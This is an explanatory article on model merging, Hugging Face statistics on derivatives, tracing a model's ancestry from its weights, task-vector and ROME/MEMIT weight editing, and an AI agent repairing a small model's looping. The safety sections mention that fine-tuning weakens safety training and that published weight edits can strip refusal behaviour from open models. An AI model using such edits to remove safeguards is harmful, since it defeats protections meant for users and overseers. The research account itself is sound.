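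The 40% share of Qwen doesn't show why IplanRio included it. The Context goes too far in arguing that the only motive was to make the model look different from Nex. People often choose a scale below 1 to protect the base model's general ability, and Qwen did score higher than Rio on three of the tests on the original card. IplanRio might also have wanted a compromise between the two models as a starting point for distillation.

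### Developers who merge their own checkpoints

Large developers also use merging, but with parent models they trained themselves. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes averaging models from experiments with different data and training settings at each stage of post-training. This is a model soup, and it means the developer doesn't have to rely on one run.

Cohere, a Canadian company, had a different reason for merging in its 2025 model Command A. Its technical report describes training separate expert versions from a shared checkpoint, merging them into one model, and then training and merging again. Teams working on code, languages or safety could each improve their own version without waiting for the others, and a team that found better data had to retrain only its own version. Training a single model would have required all the teams to agree on one mixture of data.

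Meta and Cohere each paid to fine-tune the parent models, so merging saved them coordination and repeated runs rather than the cost of fine-tuning. They could also start every parent from the same checkpoint, choose data so that the versions fit together, and test on private questions, which outsiders can't do. They trained some of the merged models further. If IplanRio did merge and then distil, it also trained after merging, but it relied mainly on another laboratory's fine-tuning.

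### Licences and credit

The two parents of Rio 3.5 were free to use. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify a work, combine it with others and sell the result. As AkitaOnRails explains, someone who passes on a modified version still has duties:

- give recipients a copy of the licence
- mark the files they changed
- keep the original copyright and attribution notices
- include the contents of the NOTICE file, if the original has one

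Someone who merges models may put their own contribution under a different licence, such as MIT, but the parents' licence terms still apply. IplanRio's original model card listed the whole model under MIT and left out Nex-AGI. AkitaOnRails considers this bad manners and possibly a breach of the licence, but doesn't call it plagiarism in the legal sense. Apache 2.0 sets no minimum share, so a parent counts as a source whether it makes up 5% or 60% of a merge.

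Mergeable models nearly always share a base, and the base's licence conditions apply to all of them, which limits conflicts between the parents' licences. For example, a merge of several Llama 3.1 models has to follow Meta's licence, which requires the name of a published derivative to begin with "Llama". Conflicts come from conditions that fine-tuners add. Anyone who merges models has to satisfy every parent's licence at once, so the strictest one usually determines how the merge can be used. If one parent allows any use and another only non-commercial use, the merge is for non-commercial use only.

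Sometimes no licence for the merge would comply with both parent models' licences. Suppose one fine-tuner uses a Creative Commons share-alike licence that allows commercial use and requires derivatives to carry the same terms, while another bans commercial use. The first licence forbids adding that ban to the merge, but the second requires it. Whoever publishes the merge would need permission from one of the fine-tuners.

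All of this assumes that licences written for software and creative works apply to weights as they do to code or text, which AkitaOnRails notes is still a grey area. It isn't settled whether weights, which a training program computes, qualify for copyright at all, and no court seems to have ruled on a merged model. The Rio case led to a corrected web page and an apology, close to what Nex-AGI had asked for when it wrote that "attribution matters".

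Correcting a model's page doesn't update the copies of that model. The Manusagents copy still has the original card and lists only Qwen as the base model. tarruda's compressed version credits both Nex-AGI and Qwen and gives the licence as Apache 2.0. Another set of compressed files, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, has a warning that the parent model has gone offline but still describes Rio as based on Qwen alone. Someone who starts from a copy that names only Qwen can omit Nex-AGI again without knowing that it did most of the fine-tuning.

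## What share of derivative models is made by merging?

In February 2026, about 2% of the derivative models on Hugging Face that named a parent were labeled "merge". This is the most recent published count, but more than two-thirds of the models on the site don't name a parent, and the researchers relied on labels without checking the weights. Leaving out adapters and compressed copies more than doubles the share.

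### How a model gets the label

A model card on Hugging Face can begin with a block of structured entries. One of them, base_model, names the model's parent or parents. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the site uses this entry to sort derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and merges. A quantised copy is the same model stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory. The uploader declares a merge by listing two or more base models. The site infers the type of derivative, but the uploader can set it by hand.

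Software fills in many of these entries. Many libraries add them when someone uploads a model, and mergekit writes a model card that lists the parent models and adds the tags "merge" and "mergekit". People who upload files without such a tool have to type the entries themselves, and many don't.

Hugging Face employees sometimes add missing `base_model` entries to other people's models. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c proposed one for a quantised copy by bartowski, who publishes such copies of many popular models. bartowski promised to include the entry from then on, so some earlier copies presumably lacked it. nielsr proposed the same entry for a Qwen-type model in *Add metadata and improve model card*.

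Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the site's models have a listed parent. Some of the others have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. A model's card can also list only some of its parents. The original card for Rio 3.5 listed only Qwen, so a count based on it would have classed the model as a fine-tune rather than a merge.

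### Counts of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these entries for 1.86 million models and drew family trees from them. They left merges out of their main analysis because a model with two parents doesn't fit into a tree. They don't give a number for merges, saying only that they are "considerably more rare" than the other types.

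Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) do give numbers in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. On 3 February 2026 they downloaded the records of all 2,556,240 public models on the site. They looked for each model's parent first in the tags that the site generates, then in three other places, such as an adapter's settings file. They found a parent for 750,495 models. About 97,000 of these are missing from the table, apparently because their entries were faulty or the type of derivative was unclear.

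| Type | Models | Share of derivatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 37.3 |
| Quantised copies | 124,908 | 19.1 |
| Merges | 14,455 | 2.2 |
| Total | 653,042 | 100 |

Wei and colleagues also report 61,386 base models. Adding the derivatives gives 714,428 models, but their network contains only 685,139. The difference of 29,289 is almost exactly the number of models that have both a parent and derivatives of their own (29,286), so Wei and colleagues probably counted those models both as base models and as derivatives. If so, the double counting doesn't affect the share of derivatives made by merging.

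The same figures give a rough estimate of how many parents a merge has. The network has 682,785 links from a model to a parent, 29,743 more than it has derivatives. If every adapter, fine-tune and quantised copy has one parent, the extra links all belong to merges, which would average about three parents each.

### What to compare merges with

The second column of the next table shows an invented example of 100 derivatives: 50 quantised copies, 30 adapters, 15 fine-tunes and 5 merges. The third column shows the same calculation with the real counts from February 2026.

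| Merges as a share of | Invented example | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All derivatives | 5 of 100 (5%) | 14,455 of 653,042 (2.2%) |
| Derivatives without quantised copies | 5 of 50 (10%) | 14,455 of 528,134 (2.7%) |
| Fine-tunes and merges only | 5 of 20 (25%) | 14,455 of 257,957 (5.6%) |

In the invented example, someone could truthfully report either 5% or 25% for the same site. The real range is narrower because quantised copies make up less of the total than in the example, and fine-tunes make up more.

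Quantised copies can reasonably be left out of the count, because one model often has several, at different levels of compression, all meant to behave like the original. They are also hard to count because Hugging Face has no single marker for them. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit" and had to exclude names containing "unquantized". The total therefore depends on the search terms used.

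Adapters are harder to exclude because they make up most of the fine-tuning that people publish. Comparing merges with full fine-tunes makes sense only for a question about complete sets of new weights. For the broader question of how people modify open models, 2.7% is the better figure.

These percentages all include models other than language models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. If language models were half of all derivatives and included nearly all the merges, merges would be about 4% of language-model derivatives, but no published count gives the actual split between language models and other models.

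### Downloads, and the leaderboard years

Most models on Hugging Face have few users, so the number of models is a poor measure of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used the site's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Because the site's entries are often incomplete, they paid four people with a computing background to record how each model was made. The table shows the percentage of downloads that went to models made with each method.

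| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Quantisation | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Adapters and similar fine-tuning | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Merging's share was highest in 2023 and fell by almost two-thirds in 2024. Merged models reached the top places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which launched in 2023, but the leaderboard doesn't explain these changes well. It was still running when the share fell, and the share hardly changed in 2025, when the leaderboard closed.

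The 2023 figure of 3.8% may not be mainly about language models either. Text generators received only 11.0% of downloads that year, so if all the merges had been text generators, they would have made up more than a third of text-generator downloads, which seems far too high. Image generators received 27.9%, and hobbyists were already merging versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so much of the 3.8% probably came from merged image models.

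Merging's share of downloads could fall without people making fewer merges, since total downloads and the other methods grew. Counting the new merges each month would show whether merging peaked with the leaderboard. Anyone could do this, because the site has recorded creation dates since March 2022, but Wei and colleagues publish monthly figures only for all models together. Laufer and colleagues warn that changes to the site affect what people report, so a rise in labelled merges could come from better labelling.

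The download figures also undercount the use of merges, because a quantised copy of a merge counts as quantisation. Longpre and colleagues told their annotators to record only the method that produced the derivative itself. *Darwin Family* (2026), which describes a family of merged language models, reports about 96,600 downloads by 22 April 2026, of which only 33,000 were of the official files. The rest were of copies made by other people, mostly quantised. If every merge had the same ratio of copy downloads to official downloads, merging's share in 2025 would be nearly 4% instead of 1.3%. That ratio comes from one family and from approximate figures published by its makers, so it shows only that the undercount could be large.

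Merges may also have more influence than you would expect from their number. Horwitz and colleagues added up the downloads of each model's descendants and found that the total was 30% higher for merged language models than for unmerged models with the same parent. They don't claim that merging caused the difference. People may choose better parents for merges, or publish only the merges that turn out well.

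### Errors in the labels

The largest uncertainty comes from the 1.8 million records in which Wei and colleagues found no parent. If one in a hundred were an undeclared merge, that would add 18,000 merges to the 14,455 they counted. Merges could still end up a smaller share of derivatives, because the same records presumably include many undeclared fine-tunes and quantised copies. Merges may also be better documented than other derivatives, since Horwitz and colleagues found that people make many of them with a few popular tools that usually write the parents' names into the model card.

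Some models with the merge label aren't merges of weights. Wei and colleagues define a merge as a mathematical combination of several models' weights without further training, but their own illustration includes Eagle2.5-8B, an Nvidia model that handles images as well as text. Its listed parents include an image encoder and a Qwen language model. The weights of these two models can't be averaged, so Eagle2.5-8B most likely contains them side by side and probably got the label because it has several base models.

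Eagle2.5-8B is probably not the only such case. The largest connected group in the network contains 299,490 models, including Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. These three have different architectures, so no ordinary merge could combine them. They can be in one group only if some models list parents from unrelated families, either because those models join separate neural networks, as Eagle seems to, or because the listed parents are wrong.

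Folded adapters are also called merges, which causes a different error. For example, *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a model whose makers folded in an adapter after each stage of training. Such a model has one base model, so Hugging Face will normally class it as a fine-tune unless the uploader chooses otherwise. The confusion affects counts made by searching names and tags for the word "merge" more.

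The labels also describe only the last step in making a model. If someone merges two models, fine-tunes the result and then publishes a quantised copy, only the first of the three new models is labelled a merge. The share of models that are merges or descend from one must therefore be higher than 2.2%. Wei and colleagues could calculate this share from their network, but they don't report it.

Automated uploads, by contrast, push the number up. Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search produced 1,000 candidate merges. If fifteen people each ran such a search and published every candidate, they could account for the whole count. Longpre and colleagues exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads from their main sample, which removes more than half of all models but only 2.4% of downloads. A similar rule would remove most discarded test merges.

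Public records leave out private models, so nobody outside a company can count the merges it doesn't release. Llama 3 also counts as a base model, although Meta averaged checkpoints while making it. Deletions are a smaller problem. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models they identified were no longer on the site.

### Recovering ancestry from the weights

Weights contain evidence of where a model came from, even if its card is blank. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, built a method called MoTHer on two regularities. The first is that fine-tuning moves weights only a short way, so a parent and child are close together. For models u and v with L layers, they measure

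distance(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

where uₗ and vₗ are the weight tables of layer l. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models on the tree. For models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, they use the rank of the difference between the tables instead.

The distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For this they use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a list of numbers contains:

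score(u) = Σ average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w stands for the weights in one layer, μ is their mean, and the sum runs over layers. They found that extreme values become more common during pre-training and less common during fine-tuning. So if one model is a fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher score is probably the parent. The program then searches for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that point the wrong way.

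MoTHer did much worse on models from Hugging Face. Horwitz and colleagues tested it against a newer method on three families of these models with known links, measuring the percentage of links each method recovered.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign every model to the most common parent | 15.0 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| MoTHer | 32.8 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| Newer method | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 |

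The newer method improves on MoTHer by adding two rules based on how people use the site. Parents are almost always older than their children (99.73% of declared links), and quantised copies almost never have children (99.41% have none). Without the second rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%, because a quantised copy is too similar to the original to identify which is the parent. The method also needs little compute, since a sample of 100 neurons per model was usually enough.

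These accuracy figures come from models that declare their parents, and undeclared ones may be harder to place. The figures also don't show that the method can find undeclared merges. MoTHer allows each model only one parent, and the newer method copies a merge's parents from its model card when the card lists them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a way to trace ancestry using 455 language models, but its test cases are chains of fine-tuned models.

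Distance between weights is an unreliable way to identify a merge's parents. In the four-weight example, the plain average of parents A and B is 0.37 from the base model and 0.43 from each parent, so a program that looks for the closest model would misclassify it as a fine-tune of the base. The problem gets worse with more parents. If twelve parents have equally long task vectors at right angles to one another, their average is more than three times as far from each parent as from the base.

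Angles work better. The average of N such task vectors has a cosine of 1/√N with each of them, which is 0.71 for two parents and 0.29 for twelve, whereas an unrelated fine-tune of the same base would have a cosine near 0. An investigator could subtract the base model, pick out the public fine-tunes with clearly positive cosines, and fit

θ − θ₀ = Σ αᵢτᵢ + remainder

This is the calculation that exposed the Rio merge, extended to several parents. It should work for averages and task arithmetic, but less well for TIES or DARE, which discard many of the parents' weight changes. A large remainder could mean a private parent, further training or a method that isn't a weighted sum, and the fit alone isn't enough to determine which.

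### What a sound estimate would need

A sound estimate would start with a random sample of all public models of one kind, such as language models, including those with blank model cards. Researchers would remove duplicates, identify each model's base model, and use the weights to test whether it has multiple parents. They would report separately the models whose last step was a merge and those with a merge anywhere in their ancestry, and would count downloads of quantised copies toward the model they were made from.

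If the true share is about 2%, a random sample of only 3,000 derivatives would be enough to measure it to within half a percentage point, 19 times out of 20. But the test for merges would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the other derivatives, it would find about as many false merges as real ones, and the estimate would be about twice the true share.

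## How far can facts and behaviour be changed by editing weights directly?

Adding or subtracting a task vector can change a model's general behaviour, for example by making it less toxic, letting it chat in a new language, or restoring safety it lost in fine-tuning, usually with modest side effects. Edits to single facts are less dependable. The first methods scored close to 100% on the tests in their original papers, but scores fall, for some methods almost to zero, when the model has to write the answer unaided.

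### Subtracting toxic behaviour

Ilharco and colleagues tested how well subtracting their toxic task vector reduced toxic output from GPT-2 Large. The vector came from fine-tuning on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. Each version of the model generated a thousand texts, and an automatic classifier counted the toxic ones. To check for side effects, the researchers measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens.

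| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its error on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

Subtraction removed five-sixths of the toxic texts and raised perplexity by 3%. The model in the last row wrote nothing toxic only because training had broken it, so a toxicity score is useless without a second measure. Subtraction also left fewer toxic texts than fine-tuning on polite comments did (8 against 18 in a thousand), although chance could produce a gap nearly that large.

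Perplexity on encyclopaedia articles is a narrow check on side effects, because a model could have a perplexity of 16.9 and still be worse than before at explaining why a remark is insulting.

Ilharco and colleagues cut their largest image model's average accuracy on the eight tasks they wanted it to forget from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector caused the same loss on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%.

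Researchers have since used subtraction to reduce untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination, according to Zeng and colleagues. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) explain in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* that side effects arise when fine-tuning changes weights that other tasks rely on. To avoid this, they fine-tune only the weights that affect the model's output least, which turned out to be much the same across tasks. Like linearised fine-tuning, this doesn't help someone who downloads finished models.

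### Chat vectors

A base model only continues text. Meta turned Llama 2 into a chat model by fine-tuning it on example answers and then on human preferences between answers, which is expensive to repeat for every language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, reused that work by subtraction and addition:

θ_new = θ_CP + (θ_chat − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is Llama 2, θ_chat is Meta's chat version, and θ_CP is Llama 2 after continued pre-training in another language. The main model, with 13 billion weights, was trained on another 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The difference in brackets is the chat vector. DARE fails on the large weight changes that continued pre-training causes, but here those changes stay in the model that receives the vector, and the vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

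They compared this with fine-tuning the Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers. GPT-4 scored replies to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Another OpenAI model judged the safety of replies to 200 prompts in each of seven fields, such as insults and crime. The table gives the average unsafe rate over the seven fields. The second group of rows uses Chinese-LLaMA, a public model of the same size.

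| Model | Answer score (0–10) | Unsafe replies (%) | Safety replies in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese model, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| With the chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with the chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4 | 100 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 7.58 | 1.7 | 100 |
| With the chat vector | 7.07 | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| With half the chat vector | 4.61 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
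| Fine-tuned, with half the chat vector | 7.89 | 0.4 | 100 |

On the first model, the vector alone beat fine-tuning on both quality and safety. On Chinese-LLaMA, it produced safe answers that were mostly in the wrong language, presumably because it carried over a tendency to answer in English along with the chat skills. Halving the vector restored the Chinese but lost much of the chat ability and safety, unless the model had been fine-tuned first. Finding the right scale therefore takes test runs, which moves the method from grade (a) to grade (b).

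The order of the steps also matters. When Huang and colleagues started from Meta's chat model and then pre-trained and fine-tuned it on Chinese, it scored 6.46, and 7.9% of its replies were unsafe. Adding the chat vector at the end preserved more of Meta's chat tuning. Adding a chat vector also raised scores for a Korean model (6.08 against 4.15 for a fine-tuned version) and a Chinese model based on Mistral-7B (7.77 against 7.34). For the Chinese model, they left out the embedding and output tables because the vocabularies differed in size.

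Huang and colleagues also report that the vector did not damage the model's knowledge, since its accuracy on a Chinese multiple-choice test was 25.9% before and 26.9% after. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so the model had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. The study used no human judges and had no version of the model trained on Chinese human preferences for comparison, so we don't know how much of that training the vector replaces.

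### Putting safety back after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on maths, and found that each version gave more harmful answers. They repaired this by adding a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

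θ_repaired = θ_ft + γ(θ_chat − θ_unsafe)

θ_ft is the fine-tuned model, and θ_unsafe is a copy of the chat model that they had deliberately made unsafe with a small training run. They used the same vector for all five subjects, with γ = 0.5. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4.

| Questions | Type of fine-tuning | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | Safety vector added |
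|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three English tests | Adapter | 1.5 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| Three English tests | Full | 1.5 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | Adapter | 15.3 | 55.1 | 37.8 |
| Vietnamese | Full | 10.2 | 45.5 | 24.1 |

After full fine-tuning, the vector brought the model almost back to its original safety in English. It did much less in Chinese and Vietnamese, which suggests that a vector made from English examples transfers only partly to other languages. The figures in Bhardwaj and colleagues' summary, 5.1% and 1.5%, are slightly lower, apparently because they take the better of two variants on each test, with and without DARE.

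Ability fell only slightly, with average scores on the five subjects dropping by 0.8 points with adapters and by less than 0.1 points with full fine-tuning. However, *LSSF* (2026), a newer method, treats the safety vector as a mixture of a safety part and a part that lowers general performance, and tries to add back only the safety part.

Weight edits can also have the opposite effect, as published edits can remove refusal behaviour from open models with little loss of capability.

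### Writing one fact with ROME

Task vectors change behaviour across many inputs, whereas fact editing aims to change the answer to one question without changing other answers. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts.

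Researchers ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", recorded every internal state, and ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one state at a time to its original value, to see which states made the right answer, Seattle, more likely again. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. At that position, the feed-forward blocks mattered far more than the attention blocks.

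Meng and colleagues therefore treat the second table of a feed-forward block, W, as a memory. Its input is a key k that represents the subject, and its output Wk is a value that represents what the model recalls about the subject. Writing a fact means changing W so that one chosen key k* gives a new value v*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The change is one column multiplied by one row, which gives a table of rank one, hence the name. C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. It steers the edit away from those keys so that existing memories change as little as possible.

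A table with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) turns the key (1, 2) into (2, 7). If the new fact needs the value (4, 7), and C is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then Λ = (2, 0)/5 = (0.4, 0), and the new table has the rows (2.4, 0.8) and (1, 3). It turns the key (1, 2) into (4, 7). The key (2, −1), at a right angle to the edited one, still gives (4, −1). But the key (1, 1), which resembles the edited one, now gives (3.2, 4) instead of (2, 4). An edit is therefore most likely to affect other subjects whose keys are similar to the edited one.

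To use the formula, the editor needs k* and v*. The key, k*, is averaged over forward passes on texts that end with the subject's name. The value, v*, comes from gradient descent, which adjusts a list of numbers used in place of the block's output until the model predicts the new answer. A second term in the objective discourages changes to the model's output about what the subject is. This search doesn't change the weights, but it needs a backward pass, which ordinary use of a model doesn't, so ROME is only partly training-free. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model with a different architecture, uses the same gradient step.

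Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements, so that the model wouldn't already give the answers being inserted. After an edit, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer as more likely than the true one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects, it still favoured the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Plain fine-tuning did nearly as well on the first two tests but cut the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

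### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME's formula writes one fact, and repeating it soon damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that scores on GPT-J, a model of 6 billion weights, began to fall at 32 edits. Their alternative, MEMIT, calculates one change for all the facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁

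The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and those of M₁ are the values they should produce. R is the difference between those values and the ones the old table W₀ gives. C₀ again stands for existing memories, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new facts, which allows small errors everywhere, whereas ROME makes its one key give exactly the right value.

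It also spreads the change over several layers. For each fact, gradient descent finds the state the residual stream should have after layer 8 of GPT-J. The edit to layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The program reruns the model after editing each layer because every edit alters the inputs to later layers.

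The table shows the results for 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, in per cent.

| Version of GPT-J | Prefers the new answer | Same, with the prompt rephrased | Keeps facts about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

MEMIT did best overall, though the model's score on facts that were not meant to change fell by nearly ten points. The run took 7.4 hours on a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory, or under three seconds per fact. Running the gradient searches in parallel would shorten this, according to the paper. Fine-tuning took 29 minutes and scored 99.4% in the first column, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text.

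### What fails under harder tests

In the first column, an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Both answers can still be unlikely, so the model may write something else.

Many other tests rely on teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks what it predicts at each position in the answer. The model predicts the second token after seeing the correct first token, even if it would have written a different one. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are right. Teacher forcing gives a score of 90%, but the model writes the whole answer correctly only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. At 60% per token, the score is 60%, but the model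 writes the whole answer correctly only 22% of the time.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model generated its own answers, and that the weaker methods' scores fell more.

After many edits, the gap between scores on a probability test and scores on answers the model writes can be very large. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), MEND, which uses a trained network to predict the weight changes, scored 51.5% on the probability test after 1,000 edits but 1.8% when the model wrote its answers. These are worst cases, since the study left MEND out of its main comparison because of this gap. IKE, which puts new facts into the prompt and changes no weights, fell from 68.8% to 0.4%, so the scoring must explain part of the gap.

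Free-generation tests can also be too strict, because those that demand an exact match mark correct synonyms as wrong, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out. The paper also objects that all the usual tests look only at the text a model produces, so they can't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model or only hides it for certain questions.

Repeated edits are another weakness. MEMIT wrote its 10,000 facts in one batch, but someone keeping a model up to date would edit it repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this with up to 2,000 facts on GPT-J. The model's recall of facts about similar subjects steadily got worse, and new edits erased some earlier ones, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many as ROME. These results come from an old model and the original methods, so they don't show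 the limits of newer ones.

Editing one fact also doesn't update the facts that follow from it. Meng and colleagues noted in the ROME paper that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse statement, which starts from Seattle, need separate edits. MEMIT has the same limit. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a test made up of questions that take several steps to answer. For example, a model edited to name a new prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Edited models recalled the new facts but did very badly on these questions.

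Edits can also cause unintended changes. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though neither claim follows from the edit.

Newer methods try to write whole passages into a model instead of single statements. According to *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), the edited models struggle to recall facts from a passage without the surrounding text, especially facts that come late in it. The cause it gives is again teacher forcing, this time during the edit. If a passage about a chemist mentions Lisbon in its first sentence, the model can use that to predict "Lisbon" in the fifth. The error there is low from the start, so the edit hardly changes the weights to store the fact, and the model can't answer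 when someone later asks only where the chemist worked.

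## What can an AI agent achieve by editing another model's weights?

An AI agent can find and remove a fault that stops a small language model from using skills it already has. In the best-known case, this raised a maths score sixfold. Agents can also write small game-playing networks without training. There is little evidence so far that agents can add knowledge a language model lacks. Results have also varied widely across repeated attempts at the same repair.

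In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model decides what to inspect in another model and which of its weights to change, often by writing Python code. Earlier edits such as ROME follow a formula that researchers wrote in advance. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the method in a blog post on 2 November 2026, and several other teams tested it within weeks.

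### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to improve the maths ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. Astra could read and change the weights through Python. It had practice questions and could test the current version of Qwen 50 times, on up to several hundred questions each time. It had no access to gradients, so its edits belong to grade (b), arithmetic guided by test runs.

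Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and often repeated the same passages until it reached the token limit. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 85 of the first 96 test answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular pattern of numbers that the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 kept adding. In the last table of such a block, each column holds what one hidden unit adds to the stream. The usual way to remove a direction d, scaled to length 1, from a column w is

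w′ = w − (d·w)d

where d·w is the sum of the products of matching entries. If w is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then d·w is 2 and the new column is (0.8, −0.6). The unit still adds something to the stream, but nothing along d. Astra changed 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of the two layers. That makes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results from the team's records, in per cent.

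| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The patch was small, but finding it took a session of 158 turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

### Why the edit taught no mathematics

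Most of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers, as the last row of the table shows. The original model finished only 7.0% of its MATH-500 answers and got 7.9% right, so it got about as many right as it finished. (The score can exceed the share of finished answers if some cut-off answers already contained the result.) The edited model finished 66.9% and got 48.1% right, which is at most 72% of those it finished. The share of finished answers that were right therefore didn't rise, but the newly finished answers included some to harder questions on which the model had previously looped.

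The rise on IFEval supports this explanation. The practice questions contained only maths, while IFEval tests instructions such as keeping to a word limit, but a model that never finishes its answers will fail both kinds of test.

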